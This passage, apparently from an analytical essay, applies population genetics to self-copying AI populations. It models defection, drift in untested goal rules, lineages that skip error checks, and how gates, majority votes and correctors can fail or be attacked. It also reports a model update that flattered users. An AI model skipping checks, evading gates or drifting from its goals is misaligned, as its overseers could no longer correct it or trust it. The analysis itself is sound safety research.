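They found only 36 harmful mutations that later combined with others to produce a large benefit, and 11 of these were necessary for the population's continued evolution. That is about one necessary mutation per 200,000 generations of a population, or about 560 years of daily rounds in the reference population. The rates cannot be applied there, because they depend on the programs' mutation rate and on the tasks the experiment rewarded.

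The researchers also ran populations in which they replaced every harmful mutation with a neutral or beneficial one. Those populations ended up with much lower fitness than normal ones. This supports the idea that blocking first steps can prevent later adaptations, but it also suggests that the same policy could block useful improvements.

Blocking only one kind of first step was less effective. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013) reports that populations without neutral mutations partly made up for the loss through harmful mutations followed by others that compensated for them. The benefit of harmful mutations shrank or disappeared when the researchers substantially raised or lowered the mutation rate.

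### When one event makes several changes

All the two-change figures assume that the changes arise independently. If a single event can cause both, the population doesn't have to cross the valley one step at a time.

Suppose that one in a million of the events that cause the first change also causes the second. In the reference population, we would expect about 0.73 takeovers from these double events alone, which is ten million times the figure for independent changes with a policed first step. Double events would dominate unless the fraction of first-change events that also cause the second were below one in 10^13. Hardware is unlikely to keep the fraction that low if the two changes are in neighboring bits, which can flip together. A copy that edits its successors could also make both changes at once, since it can plan for the result instead of waiting for each step to bring a benefit.

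Software updates routinely combine changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them and evaluates the result. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o included changes in how it used user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model too eager to please. The updated model flattered users and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive decisions.

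The combined model generally did well on standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and began to withdraw the update the following Monday. Nothing suggests that the model had acquired a goal of spreading, but the case shows that testing harmless-looking changes separately can miss their combined effect.

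Testing every combination of adjustments in advance quickly becomes impractical, because twenty adjustments form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all. Operators can avoid most of this work by testing only the combination they intend to release, as OpenAI did, but they still have to test for the right problem.

An update can also do harm by installing only the first change. Suppose a release gives every copy a harmless feature that would become dangerous after one more change. The whole population would have the first change within a day, and successful defectors would then arise at the one-change rate. In the reference population, the average wait for one would fall from 43 billion years to 1.4 million years.

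Testers would find nothing wrong with the release itself, so they would also have to examine versions one change away from it. In the reference population, they could try flipping each bit in turn, but nobody could list every sentence that a copy might later add to its notes.

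## What happens to goal content that nothing checks or selects?

Some sentences in a copy's notes may be about situations that no copy ever meets. If such a sentence changes, the copy behaves exactly as before, so it multiplies no faster or slower, and inspectors who watch its behavior find nothing wrong. The change is *neutral*, so chance alone decides whether it disappears or spreads to every copy. In this section, μ is the chance per copy per round that a particular neutral change arises and escapes error correction.

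### Kimura's neutral theory

The neutral theory began with Kimura's 1968 paper *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, which estimated how often a new version of a DNA letter replaces the old one throughout a mammal species. Comparisons of proteins suggested that a chain of 100 amino acids changes at one position about every 28 million years. Mammals have enough DNA to encode about 13 million such chains, so a replacement would happen somewhere in the genome roughly every two years.

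Haldane had estimated that selection replaces one gene version about every 300 generations. Kimura's estimate of the replacement rate was much higher. Selection could not have driven so many replacements, because each replacement by selection requires carriers of the old version to leave fewer offspring. Kimura concluded that most of the mutations that replaced older versions were neutral or almost neutral and had spread by chance. Many biologists at the time thought chance mattered only when a few individuals founded a new population. Kimura compared this view to explaining deep valleys by a great flood while rejecting slow erosion.

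The rate of neutral replacement is simple to derive. A population of N copies produces Nμ new neutral variants per round, and each has a 1/N chance of taking over. The expected number of replacements per round is therefore

**Nμ × 1/N = μ**

The population's size cancels out. We can also see this by tracing a far-future population's ancestry back to the present. The ancestry soon narrows to a single line of copies, and each copying in that line had a chance μ of introducing the change, however many other copies were running. *Molecular Population Genetics* gives the average time between replacements as 1/μ.

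Each replacement does take longer in a larger population. *The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant to reach fixation* (Kimura, 1970) gives an average of 4Ne generations for organisms with two versions of each gene. AI copies have one version of their heritable state, so the average is 2Ne, with a standard deviation of 54% of that. In the reference population, if Ne equals the full population of 10^12, a neutral variant that takes over does so in an average of about 5.5 billion years, with a standard deviation of about 3 billion.

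At μ = 10^-15, we would expect 0.37 replacements per kind of change in a trillion years, or a 31% chance of at least one. If a goal had 1,000 unused parts, each changing at this rate, about 300 would have changed by then. To keep the expected number of replacements among all 1,000 parts below one, μ would have to be below about 2.7 × 10^-18.

### Ohta's nearly neutral theory

In the 1970s, Kimura's colleague Tomoko Ohta extended the theory to changes with slight effects. When Nes is small, Kimura's formula for the chance of takeover gives a replacement rate of about

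**μ(1 + Nes)**

If Ne is 10^12, a disadvantage of 10^-13 lowers the rate by only 10%. Even at a disadvantage of 1/Ne, the rate is still about a third of the neutral rate. *The Case for Junk DNA* therefore treats any variant with |s| below 1/Ne as effectively neutral.

These slightly harmful changes need not build up forever. *Weak Negative and Positive Selection and the Drift Load at Splice Sites* describes slightly worse and slightly better letters replacing each other at random at the same position in DNA, even in a constant environment. Only four letters are possible at each position, so chance often restores the best one. Chance would rarely restore a written rule, because it has far more wrong versions than right ones.

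The theory predicts that in species with a smaller Ne, a larger share of protein-altering mutations are effectively neutral. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (2026) found no significant relationship when it analysed all its species together. The relationship appeared after accounting for whether species reproduce sexually, and asexual species had more of these mutations. AI copies that never combine their heritable states resemble the asexual species.

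According to *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022), biologists still dispute how many mutations spread by genetic draft. Draft also makes selection worse at removing slightly harmful changes, because it reduces the effective population size (Ne). With one sweep per century, which limits Ne to about 36,500, a change with a disadvantage of one in a million would take over at nearly the same rate as a neutral one.

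### When only a few files count

Suppose all copies come from three stored files, and every ten years operators replace each file with a copy of one of the three, chosen at random. Selection has little effect among so few files, and a change that spreads to all three takes only about 40 years on average to do so.

Replacements still occur at a rate of μ per copying, but a line now goes through 10^11 copyings in a trillion years instead of 3.65 × 10^14. At μ = 10^-15, this lowers the expected number of replacements per kind of change from 0.37 to 0.0001. The protection comes from copying the files rarely. Ne does not contribute, because it does not affect the rate of neutral changes.

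Operators would lose the protection if they regularly rewrote the files to include what running copies had learned. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of altering a particular unused rule, the rule would change about every ten million years. Checksums would not help, because the operators would have approved the new file.

### Which parts of a goal could be neutral?

Suppose a copy needs a certain rule on a fraction f of days, and having the wrong version on such a day reduces its growth by c. The wrong version then has a disadvantage of about f × c. If a copy needs the rule once in a billion days and c is 1%, the disadvantage is 10^-11. With Ne at 10^12, selection can still preserve the rule, since about 1,000 copies in the population need it every day. With one sweep per century, a copy would have to need the rule about once a year for selection to make much difference.

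Rules for events that affect everyone at once are not tested daily in this way. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, so a population on Earth might have a rule about when to leave and what to take. Suppose that 1,000 different changes could spoil this rule, each with μ = 10^-15. After a billion years, on average, 31% of copies would have a spoiled version.

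How that 31% is distributed depends on Ne. If Ne is 10^12, a billion years is too short for most variants to take over, so good and spoiled versions would coexist, and the good one would probably still be more common. If sweeps occur every century, nearly all copies have the same version at any given time, and there is a 31% chance that it is a spoiled one.

The meaning of a concept can also change without affecting everyday behavior. Two copies told to protect people might agree about every person they meet but disagree about whether a software reproduction of a human brain counts as a person. Priorities can change in the same way, because a copy told to preserve records and save energy reveals which matters more only when it can't do both.

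### When a neutral change starts to matter

Kimura later proposed that neutral changes could prepare a population for rapid evolution. *Kimura’s Theory of Non-Adaptive Radiation and Peto’s Paradox* describes the proposal in four stages. A population escapes some constraint, neutral variants accumulate and spread by drift, a new environment makes some of them useful, and competition produces extensive adaptation. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* likewise says that variation from neutral evolution can help a population adapt to new conditions.

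Among AI copies, the first stage might occur when operators drop a test that no copy has failed for a million years. If an untested variant had drifted to 1% of the population when a change in conditions gave it a 1% advantage, it would make up half the population in about 15 months. A new variant with the same advantage would have a 98% chance of dying out, and if it survived, it would take about seven years to reach half. If the variant had already drifted to every copy, selection could not act until another change restored the original, and all copies would fail together.

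Operators can keep a rule from becoming neutral by simulating the situation it covers, provided they think of that situation first. Forethought suggests testing high-stakes situations much more often than ordinary ones. If operators tested one copy in 1,000 each day and repaired those that failed, a spoiled rule would have a disadvantage of 0.1%. The expected number of replacements would then fall from 0.37 to 0.01 with one sweep per century, and it would be practically zero without sweeps. With only three files, the operators would have to test copies made from each file.

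### When correct processing changes a goal

Learning might shift an AI's values, and error correction does not prevent this. Forethought thinks a shift in the concepts that define a goal may be especially hard to handle, because it is unclear what would then happen to the goal.

*Structural Drift* applies the mathematics of genetic drift to sequences of learners. If each copy had a one-in-a-billion chance per day of shifting one untested concept through learning, and copies passed on their versions, the shared meaning would change about once every 2.7 million years, or about 365,000 times in a trillion years.

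Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several remedies. An institution could store its goal as one or more minds, and start one from its saved state whenever it faces a difficult question. That mind would learn only what it needed to judge the case. The institution could also start many copies, give them the arguments in different orders, and see whether they reach the same answer. Less-informed copies could supervise more-informed ones, and a majority vote among the copies could cancel out random differences between them.

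| Remedy | Drift it deals with | Drift it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to a saved state | Everything learned since the save | Flaws in the saved state and shifts caused by the new briefing |
| Comparison of copies briefed differently | Shifts that depend on the order or wording of the briefing | Shifts that every briefing causes |
| Less-informed supervisors | Departures that they can recognize from a summary | Changes that the summary hides |
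| Majority vote | Independent random shifts | Shifts that most voters share |

Majority votes work very well when copies drift independently. If each copy has a 10% chance of having drifted, a majority of 11 copies is wrong at most 0.03% of the time, and a majority of 101 about once in 10^24 votes. But if each has a 60% chance of having drifted in the same direction, 101 voters choose the wrong answer 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a single copy.

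Copies are likely to share changes to their goals because they share ancestors. In the reference population at μ = 10^-15, two randomly chosen copies would have different versions of a given untested rule only about 0.2% of the time, according to a formula Kimura gives for genes, adapted to one version per copy. They would nearly always agree whether or not they had the original rule. A vote among running copies would therefore recover the most common version, but checking whether the makers intended that version requires a saved original.

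Testers may also drift if they study the same information as the copies they test. Forethought answers that a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm and have everyone reset. That works only if some testers are unaffected and the others cannot overrule them.

If an argument kept causing trouble, a cautious institution could stop its systems from encountering it, or even halt philosophical and technological progress. This would also prevent changes that many people would welcome. A commenter on one of Robin Hanson's essays asks whether we would be better off if our culture had been frozen in 1500. Stopping technology too early could also trap the population on Earth.

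Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid, but says it has no argument that rules out every source of drift. The remedies are most convincing for a population that keeps its original files and rarely needs to learn anything new.

### Would digital minds suffer cultural drift?

Hanson thinks human culture is already drifting in a harmful direction. According to *Our Big Oops*, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures three centuries ago. War, famine and disease tested them, and neighbors soon replaced a culture whose norms had become harmful. Today cultures are less varied, selection among them is weaker, and norms change faster. Hanson sees falling fertility as one result.

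In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson asks whether AI systems or brain emulations would have the same problem. If people made them in our image, they would take their norms from a shared culture, and Hanson sees no reason to expect their rate of internal drift to be very different, relative to their faster pace of life. Variety might rise or fall. Selection would probably be much stronger, because people could make digital minds faster than the economy grows, which would push wages down to subsistence. Digital minds might therefore solve the problem, unless humans controlled them too tightly for them to form their own cultures. Hanson considers the loss of this possible solution a neglected downside of AI safety efforts.

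A unified population of copies would have little variety and no rival cultures, so on Hanson's account it would be very exposed to drift. But selection between cultures would not help the copies' makers much, because it preserves norms that help a culture survive and grow, which may not be the norms the makers chose.

One objection is that much of what Hanson describes is selection, not drift. Genetic drift has no preferred direction, whereas fertility has fallen in many countries. If norms that favor small families spread because they benefit the individuals who adopt them, selection within a culture is harming the culture as a whole. Mesoudi (2020) describes another directional process, in which people alter ideas in consistent ways as they pass them on. In Hanson's defense, random changes to a well-adapted culture would mostly make it worse, so drift could also look like steady decline.

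The distinction matters for AI copies because voting cancels only random changes. Learning from the same sources can turn even random errors into shared ones. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson argues that abstract values are hard to copy because each learner has to infer them from other people's behavior. Learners' errors may cancel if many of them study different examples, but people often learn from the same few films, songs and historical events. Copies that all read the same popular notes would have the same problem.

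Operators could look for shared drift by keeping several groups of copies apart, with separate notes, and comparing them every few years. If the groups' goals moved in different directions, the cause would probably be chance, and a vote among the groups might recover the original goals. If the goals all moved the same way, the groups would still agree with one another, so the operators would notice the change only by comparing them with a saved copy.

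## Would error correction itself erode?

The estimates so far treat the mutation rate as fixed, but it could change if copies inherit the machinery that keeps it low. Bacteria have this problem because their DNA repair genes can mutate too. Among AI copies, a lineage that stopped comparing its copies with a saved original could multiply slightly faster, since the comparison takes time and hardware.

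### How mutators spread

A *mutator* is a lineage that copies itself less accurately than its neighbors. Harmful mutations are much more common than helpful ones, so mutators are usually at a disadvantage, but they can still take over by hitchhiking. A mutator also produces more of the rare helpful mutations, and its faulty repair gene spreads with them. According to *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria*, this requires that large improvements still be available and that lineages not exchange genes, which would separate the faulty gene from the helpful mutations.

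The best evidence comes from the biologist Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, which began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. *Changing Mutation Rates*, the experiment's own account, reports that six of the 12 had become mutators by generation 50,000. Their rate of point mutations (changes to a single DNA letter) typically rose about 100-fold.

Such a large increase in the mutation rate puts the mutators at only a small disadvantage, which the researchers estimated at about 1%. The original strain had about one point mutation per 2,000 offspring, so at 100 times that rate about 95% of offspring still have no new mutation. Many of the mutations that do occur are harmless in the laboratory.

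They also explain why mutators won so often. Damage to any of about a dozen genes can create a mutator, so new ones keep appearing, and they might make up 0.05% of a population at any time. Each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next successful improvement, so about 5% of sweeps start in a mutator. The chance that at least one of 14 sweeps starts in a mutator is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. After that, mutators are hard to displace, because once they are half of the population, the odds are 100 to 1 that the next improvement arises in one of them.

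Some populations later became more accurate again. As improvements run out, the harm from bad mutations starts to outweigh the benefit of finding good ones. In one population, two lineages independently cut the mutation rate by about half. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) found that mutation rates fell clearly in three of the six mutator populations and subtly in a fourth. One population returned to roughly its original accuracy. Its repair gene had broken by generation 2,250, and a reversal of that mutation had spread to every cell by generation 42,250. At one generation a day, the 40,000 generations in between would take about 110 years.

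Error correction is probably harder to regain than to lose. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* cites an estimate that about one *E. coli* cell in a million becomes a mutator per generation, and describes the reverse change as likely to be rarer because it has to restore a lost function. For AI copies, regaining error correction would also not undo any changes to their goals that had already occurred.

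Suppose one lineage a day starts skipping checks in the reference population, and policing removes 1% of the copies that skip checks each day. One copy in 10^10 would then be skipping checks. If skipping checks made a copy 100 times as likely to produce an improvement, and one improvement swept the population each century, about 100 sweeps would start in lineages that skip checks over a trillion years.

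This example assumes that AI copies, like bacteria, find improvements through random errors. They would more likely design them, and careless file copying would not help with that. The closer counterpart of a mutator is a lineage that skips reviewing its own edits and can therefore try many more.

### The drift-barrier hypothesis

The biologist Michael Lynch uses the *drift-barrier hypothesis* to explain why selection hasn't made copying perfect, even though most mutations that matter are harmful. In *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate* (2016), Lynch, Ackerman and colleagues argue that selection mainly favors greater accuracy, and that drift limits how accurate copying can become. As copying improves, fewer errors remain to be removed. Eventually a further improvement has so little benefit that whether it spreads depends on chance.

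To find the limit, let U again be the average number of new harmful changes per copy per round. In the long run, these changes multiply a lineage's growth by about e^(−U). A lineage that lowers U by a small amount ΔU therefore gains an advantage of about ΔU, and selection favors it reliably only if

**ΔU > 1/Ne**

Lynch (2012) gives the limit as 1/(2Ne) for organisms with two versions of each gene. AI copies have only one version, so their limit is 1/Ne. If each improvement removes a tenth of the remaining errors, progress stops when 0.1 × U = 1/Ne, or U = 10/Ne, where U is the number of harmful changes per copy. With Ne at 10^12, that is one harmful change per 100 billion copies. With one sweep per century, Ne is about 36,500 and the rate is one per 3,650 copies. With only three stored files, selection could not maintain accuracy at all.

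Selection for accuracy should be stronger among AI copies than among animals with the same Ne. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains that in a sexual species, selection acts against a gene that causes mutations through only about one generation of those mutations, because recombination soon separates the gene from the damage. When a lineage copies whole files, whatever causes the errors stays together with all the damage they do.

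The main evidence for the hypothesis is that species with a larger Ne and more functional DNA have lower mutation rates per DNA letter, as Lynch, Ali and colleagues report in *The divergence of mutation rates and spectra across the Tree of Life*. These rates vary about a thousandfold across species. The amount of functional DNA matters because selection acts on the total harm that mutations do per genome. This may explain why some single-celled organisms with large genomes copy each letter more accurately than bacteria do, as *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) notes.

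Wei, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, tested the idea directly by growing *E. coli* for 1,000 days at different population sizes. In the smaller populations, the point mutation rate of normal strains rose slightly, by 1.3-fold at an effective population size of about 7.5 million and 1.5-fold at about 1,300. Strains that started with a broken repair system became more accurate, with rates falling by 17% and 42%. Both results fit the hypothesis, since selection against errors is stronger when errors are more common.

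The exception was normal populations given fresh nutrients every ten days. Their average mutation rate rose 121-fold, and mutations in repair genes appeared after as few as 59 generations. Populations that waited 100 days for nutrients changed much less, although their effective population size was probably smaller. The researchers attribute the large increase to hitchhiking.

### Is the barrier what really limits accuracy?

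Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, argue that selection has not pushed yeast's copying accuracy close to the drift barrier, the limit set by genetic drift. They calculate that yeast has over 3,000 times as many harmful mutations per generation as the drift barrier would allow. They also let yeast lines accumulate mutations while repeatedly reducing each line to a single cell, which nearly eliminated selection. Of the 44 lines whose mutation rates they compared, 19 became significantly less accurate, but 13 became significantly more accurate, and ten of those at least halved their mutation rate. If accuracy had already been close to its limit, random changes should rarely have improved it that much.

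Liu and Zhang also question the pattern across species. Biologists usually estimate Ne by dividing a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate. If they overestimate the mutation rate, they underestimate Ne, so measurement errors alone can make the two appear related.

Animals are another difficulty for the simple hypothesis. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) finds that nearly all animals have between 10^-9 and 10^-8 mutations per letter per generation, even though their generation times vary about a thousandfold. Long-lived species tend to have a small Ne, so the hypothesis predicts that they will be less accurate. A modified version may explain why they are not. If a faulty gene adds mutations every year, it does more damage before a long-lived animal reproduces, so selection against it is stronger.

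The rival explanation most relevant to AI is the *cost of fidelity*. Proofreading and repair take time and energy, so selection may stop improving accuracy when the next improvement would take more of them than it is worth. Liu and Zhang think this is the more likely reason why mutation rates stay well above the barrier, and experiments with viruses have found a tradeoff between speed and accuracy. If Liu and Zhang are right, selection among AI copies would allow error rates far above 10/Ne.

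### When does skipping checks pay?

In this section, c is the share of its resources that a lineage saves by skipping checks, and p is the chance per round that policing removes one of its copies. The lineage also suffers ΔU extra harmful changes per copy per round. When all three are small, its net advantage is about c − ΔU − p, so it spreads when

**c > ΔU + p**

Suppose c = 10^-6, which is less than a tenth of a second per day. The hardware figures gave at most about 1.5 × 10^-6 heritable changes per copy per round. If the check would have caught all of them, and one in ten slows copying, ΔU is 1.5 × 10^-7. Without policing, a lineage that skips the check has a net advantage of 8.5 × 10^-7. Each new lineage of this kind has only about a two-in-a-million chance of lasting, but one that did last would take over the reference population in roughly 90,000 years.

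Policing could prevent this by catching each such copy about once every 3,200 years on average.

Copies gain much more by skipping some checks than others. If every copy runs each calculation on three machines and takes a majority vote, a lineage that uses one machine saves two thirds of its resources and can grow three times as fast. It could go from one copy to half the reference population in about 25 days. Errors take time to accumulate, so if each harmful change slows copying by 1%, the lineage would by then have suffered only about a fifth of the eventual slowdown. The careful copies would already be gone by the time the lineage crossed the error threshold, if it ever did, or mutated fast enough for selection itself to stop working. *Genomic mutation rates that neutralize adaptive evolution and natural selection* (Gerrish, Colato and Sniegowski, 2012) calculates the rates at which selection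 stops working.

Checks on goals are especially vulnerable, because ΔU includes only changes that slow copying. A copy with a changed goal may multiply just as fast, so a check that catches such changes gives its lineage no advantage. Without policing, selection would keep checks that preserve copying ability but remove a check on goals if it slowed copying by more than about one part in a trillion.

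### Designed accuracy

So far this treats accuracy as something that competing lineages have to maintain for their own benefit. AI developers can choose it instead, and they can choose far more of it than selection would keep. Suppose that an unchecked copy has U = 0.01, and that each layer of checks catches 90% of the remaining harmful changes. The reference population would then have:

| What sets the number of layers | Layers | Harmful changes per copy per round |
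|---|---|---|
| Selection, if each layer costs 10^-6 of resources | 4 | 10^-6 |
| Selection, if layers are free | 10 | 10^-12 |
| A designer who chooses 20 layers | 20 | 10^-22 |

Selection rejects the fifth layer because it would prevent only 9 × 10^-7 harmful changes per copy, slightly less than it costs. At the same price, all 20 layers would take only 0.002% of the population's resources. (The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently.)

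Even evolved organisms don't copy their DNA as accurately as they could. Liu and Zhang found that deleting one yeast gene lowered the mutation rate by 42%, and they suggest that genome editing could make other organisms more accurate too. The deletion also slowed growth under some conditions, so selection might well reverse it in the wild, but a designer could accept the slower growth.

Accuracy can also be a condition of being copied. The hardware that starts new copies could reject any file without proof that it had passed every check. This gate is a form of policing. A lineage that dropped two of its three machines would gain only if more than a third of its copies passed the gate, while one that saved just one part in a million would need practically all of its copies to pass.

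Bacteria have no such gate, and they pass on mutations that disable their repair genes. A gate on separate hardware is not part of what AI copies inherit, so a mutation in a copy cannot weaken it, although a capable defector might still attack it.

The protection is weaker if the gates compete. Suppose 1,000 data centers each have their own gate, and centers with laxer gates fill up faster and supply the software for new centers. Lax gates would then spread among data centers, just as skipping checks spreads among copies. Drift would also be strong, because there are only 1,000 gates. Makers could avoid this by installing every gate from the same stored file and fixing each center's share of the hardware in advance.

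### What corrects the corrector?

A gate can fail, and so can the system that inspects it. Checking every corrector with another one would require an endless series, so any finite system has a top corrector that nothing checks.

The usual reply is that correctors can check one another, so no further corrector has to supervise them. Suppose there are five, each fails independently about once in a million days, and the others restore a failed one within a day. A majority fails only if at least three fail on the same day. The probability of that is about 10 × (10^-6)³ = 10^-17 a day, so the expected number of majority failures over a trillion years is about 0.004.

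This depends on fast repair. If restoring a failed corrector took a year, a majority would be out of action at the same time about 1,500 times in a trillion years. Without any repair, half of the correctors would fail within about 1,900 years, however many there were at the start.

Remmelt (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, raises the broader objection that a control algorithm consists only of digital processing, whereas evolution works through all the physical interactions between an AI's components and their environment. Correctors that compare files would miss a change in how a robot arm wears out. But such a change can contribute to evolution only if it affects what later copies or machines inherit, and a gate can limit that. The objection is strongest for things the gate has to let through in new forms, such as learned notes and improved hardware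 designs, because there is no correct version to compare them with.

Mutual checking can also miss faults that the correctors share. All five might have the same software bug or rely on the same wrong original. If an approved but faulty update changed the reference file in four of them, those four would match and would "repair" the fifth, which still had the right version. A separate archive that no update can overwrite would preserve the right version, but someone would have to consult it before accepting the majority's.

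Pressure to save resources can also weaken every corrector at once. Five independent hardware faults on one day are extremely unlikely, but one decision to cut costs could switch off the same check everywhere.

Adding layers of error correction can make each layer easier to lose. Wei and colleagues point out that selection acts on a cell's total error rate, so an improvement in one repair system can relax selection on the others. Similarly, if the first check catches almost everything, the second may find nothing for centuries. Operators who judge checks by what they catch may then remove the second check or fail to notice that it has stopped working. Testing with deliberately damaged files helps only if some of the files go straight to the later layers.

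## How do genomes suppress selfish genes, and would it work for AI copies?

Genomes restrain genes that spread at the expense of other genes, even though no operator designed the restraints. Some of these conflicts have lasted millions of years, so they offer evidence about how well such restraints work over many generations.

### Genes that spread by harming their carriers

Most genes that selection favors spread by helping their carriers leave more offspring. A *selfish genetic element* is a stretch of DNA that spreads without helping its carrier, and often harms it. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes two main kinds. *Transposons* copy themselves into new places in the genome. *Meiotic drivers* disable or outcompete the sperm, eggs or spores that lack them, so more than the usual half of a carrier's offspring inherit them.

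The *t haplotype*, a block of genes on one mouse chromosome, is a driver. A male with one copy passes it to 90–100% of his offspring because his sperm that lack it swim badly. But two copies cause death or sterility. Between zero and about 30% of mice carry the haplotype, depending on the population.

*Segregation Distorter*, a driver in fruit flies, kills sperm that carry a certain repeated DNA sequence. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, studied a strong version that all of a male's offspring inherit if nothing suppresses it. Yet Segregation Distorter stays below 10% frequency in wild populations.

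### When does a driver spread?

Mice and flies carry two versions of most genes and pass one of them to each offspring. In this section, k is the share of a carrier's offspring that receive the driver, and c is the fraction of its offspring that a carrier loses because of the driver.

In a population of constant size, individuals leave two offspring each on average, since every offspring has two parents. An ordinary gene reaches one of the two. A carrier of the driver leaves 2(1 − c) offspring, and a share k of them receive it. While the driver is rare, almost every carrier has just one copy, so the driver spreads if

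**2k(1 − c) > 1**

With k = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the left side is 1.26. The driver becomes 26% more common each generation even though its carriers lose 30% of their offspring. At k = 0.9, it would spread as long as its carriers lost less than 44% of their offspring. An ordinary gene has k = 0.5, so it spreads only if c is negative, meaning it helps its carrier.

Most drivers work in only one sex, which makes it harder for them to spread. If k, the share of a carrier's offspring that inherit the driver, is 0.9 for fathers and 0.5 for mothers, the average is 0.7. If carriers of both sexes have 0.7 times as many offspring as non-carriers, each copy of the driver leaves an average of 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98 copies in the next generation, and the driver slowly disappears.

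A driver that spreads at first may also stop partway, because individuals with two copies become more common and may be harmed more than those with one. *Mendel's First Law* (Veller, 2022) analyzes a driver that harms only individuals with two copies. If k is 0.525 and having two copies reduces an individual's offspring by 10%, the driver settles at a frequency of 50%. A quarter of individuals then have two copies, and the population produces 2.5% fewer offspring on average.

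### The parliament of genes

In *Adaptation and Diversity* (1971), the biologist Egbert Leigh explained why other genes tend to suppress drivers. A gene on a different chromosome reaches half of its carrier's offspring whether or not the driver is active. It gains nothing from drive, but it loses when it shares offspring with a driver that harms them. A mutation that suppresses the driver therefore tends to end up in healthier offspring, and selection favors it. Genes on other chromosomes greatly outnumber the driver and its neighbors, and Leigh compared them to a parliament whose majority unites against a selfish member.

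Selection on any one gene to suppress a driver can be weak. In Veller's example, a suppressor on another chromosome has an advantage of about 0.125%, so by Haldane's rule a new one has about a 0.25% chance of lasting. If the suppressor arises right next to the driver's position, the chance averages 2.5%, because a suppressor that starts beside the harmless version of the driver gene stays with it and avoids the driver's costs.

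Suppression of weak drivers may therefore come mostly from nearby genes. A simplified genome with equal chromosomes that never exchange segments would need more than 11 chromosomes before most suppressors of this driver came from chromosomes other than its own. For a driver with k = 0.75, the genome would need more than two.

The incentive also limits how much a suppressor can harm its carrier and still spread. In the same example, a suppressor on another chromosome cannot spread if it reduces its carrier's offspring by more than about 0.125%. If the reduction is more than 2.5%, the suppressor cannot spread wherever it is in the genome.

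### How much distortion goes unsuppressed?

*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models genes that gain by distorting a trait, such as the ratio of daughters to sons. When such a gene is common, a suppressor spreads if it reduces its carrier's number of offspring by less than the distortion does. In one example, suppression reduces that number by 15%, so distortions that reduce it by less than 15% persist. Scott and West expect the real reduction from suppression to be much smaller, because many suppressors use small RNA molecules to silence a gene before the cell makes any protein from it.

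Weak distorters may not stay weak, because a stronger version usually reaches more offspring and replaces the weaker one. This continues until the distorter does more harm than suppressing it would. Suppressors then spread, and the distorter loses its advantage and disappears.

Suppressors take time to arise, however. Let θ be the share of the genome that would gain from a distortion, which Leigh called a *cabal*. If new distorters and new suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, and suppression is cheap enough to evolve, an unsuppressed distorter is present for about

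**θ/(1 − θ)**

of the time. Mobile pieces of DNA called plasmids make up about 3.6% of the genome of *E. coli* on average, which gives 3.7% of the time. For the fruit fly's Y chromosome, with about 0.1% of the genes, the figure is 0.1%. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate makes no difference, because either one speeds up distorters and suppressors equally.

Scott and West leave out transposons and drivers like Segregation Distorter, which can spread without distorting a trait. The evidence on these is more mixed.

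### Successes, delays and failures

Chang and colleagues tested 90 strains of fruit flies from North Carolina. In two, the target sequence seemed to be too short for Segregation Distorter to work. Seventy-four of the other 88 reduced Segregation Distorter's transmission from 100% to below 90%. The suppressors were on the X chromosome and both other large chromosomes, as expected from Leigh's argument. Males carrying Segregation Distorter had about twice as many offspring if they also had one strong suppressor.

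Suppression can also follow quickly. The *Paris* driver spread from southeast Africa through populations of another fruit fly, *Drosophila simulans*, over about two decades, and suppressors followed only a few years behind (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019, *Ancient gene drives*).

Transposons often spread through a whole species before its defenses contain them. The *P element* entered the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from another species. According to *Hybrid Dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans Associated with a Rapid Invasion*, biologists caught the first affected wild fly in 1954, and most wild strains had the transposon by 1974. The *P element* later spread through *D. simulans* in about seven years. In *Spatiotemporal Tracking of Three Novel Transposable Element Invasions in Drosophila melanogaster*, Pianezza, Scarpa and colleagues (2025) count 11 transposon invasions of *D. melanogaster*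 in two centuries, which together enlarged its genome by about 1%. One, *Transib1*, spread from three places to every population they studied in two years.

Flies silence transposons with small RNAs that match the transposon's sequence, but this defense does not always start. Selvaraju, Wierzbicki and Kofler (2024), in *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations*, introduced the P element into three populations of 250 flies. In two, the defense emerged by about generation 20, and by generation 48 these populations had 27 and 37 copies of the transposon per set of chromosomes. The third had 151 copies and nearly died out. Its defense worked normally against other transposons, so the researchers conclude that whether it starts against a new transposon depends partly on chance.

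Beaumont, Selvaraju and colleagues (2025) found a different exception in a similar experiment, reported in *Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions*. In one population, the P-element transposon leveled off at about seven copies without the small-RNA defense. Broken copies, which could move only by using an enzyme from intact ones, had multiplied until just 2% of the copies were intact, and this apparently stopped the invasion.

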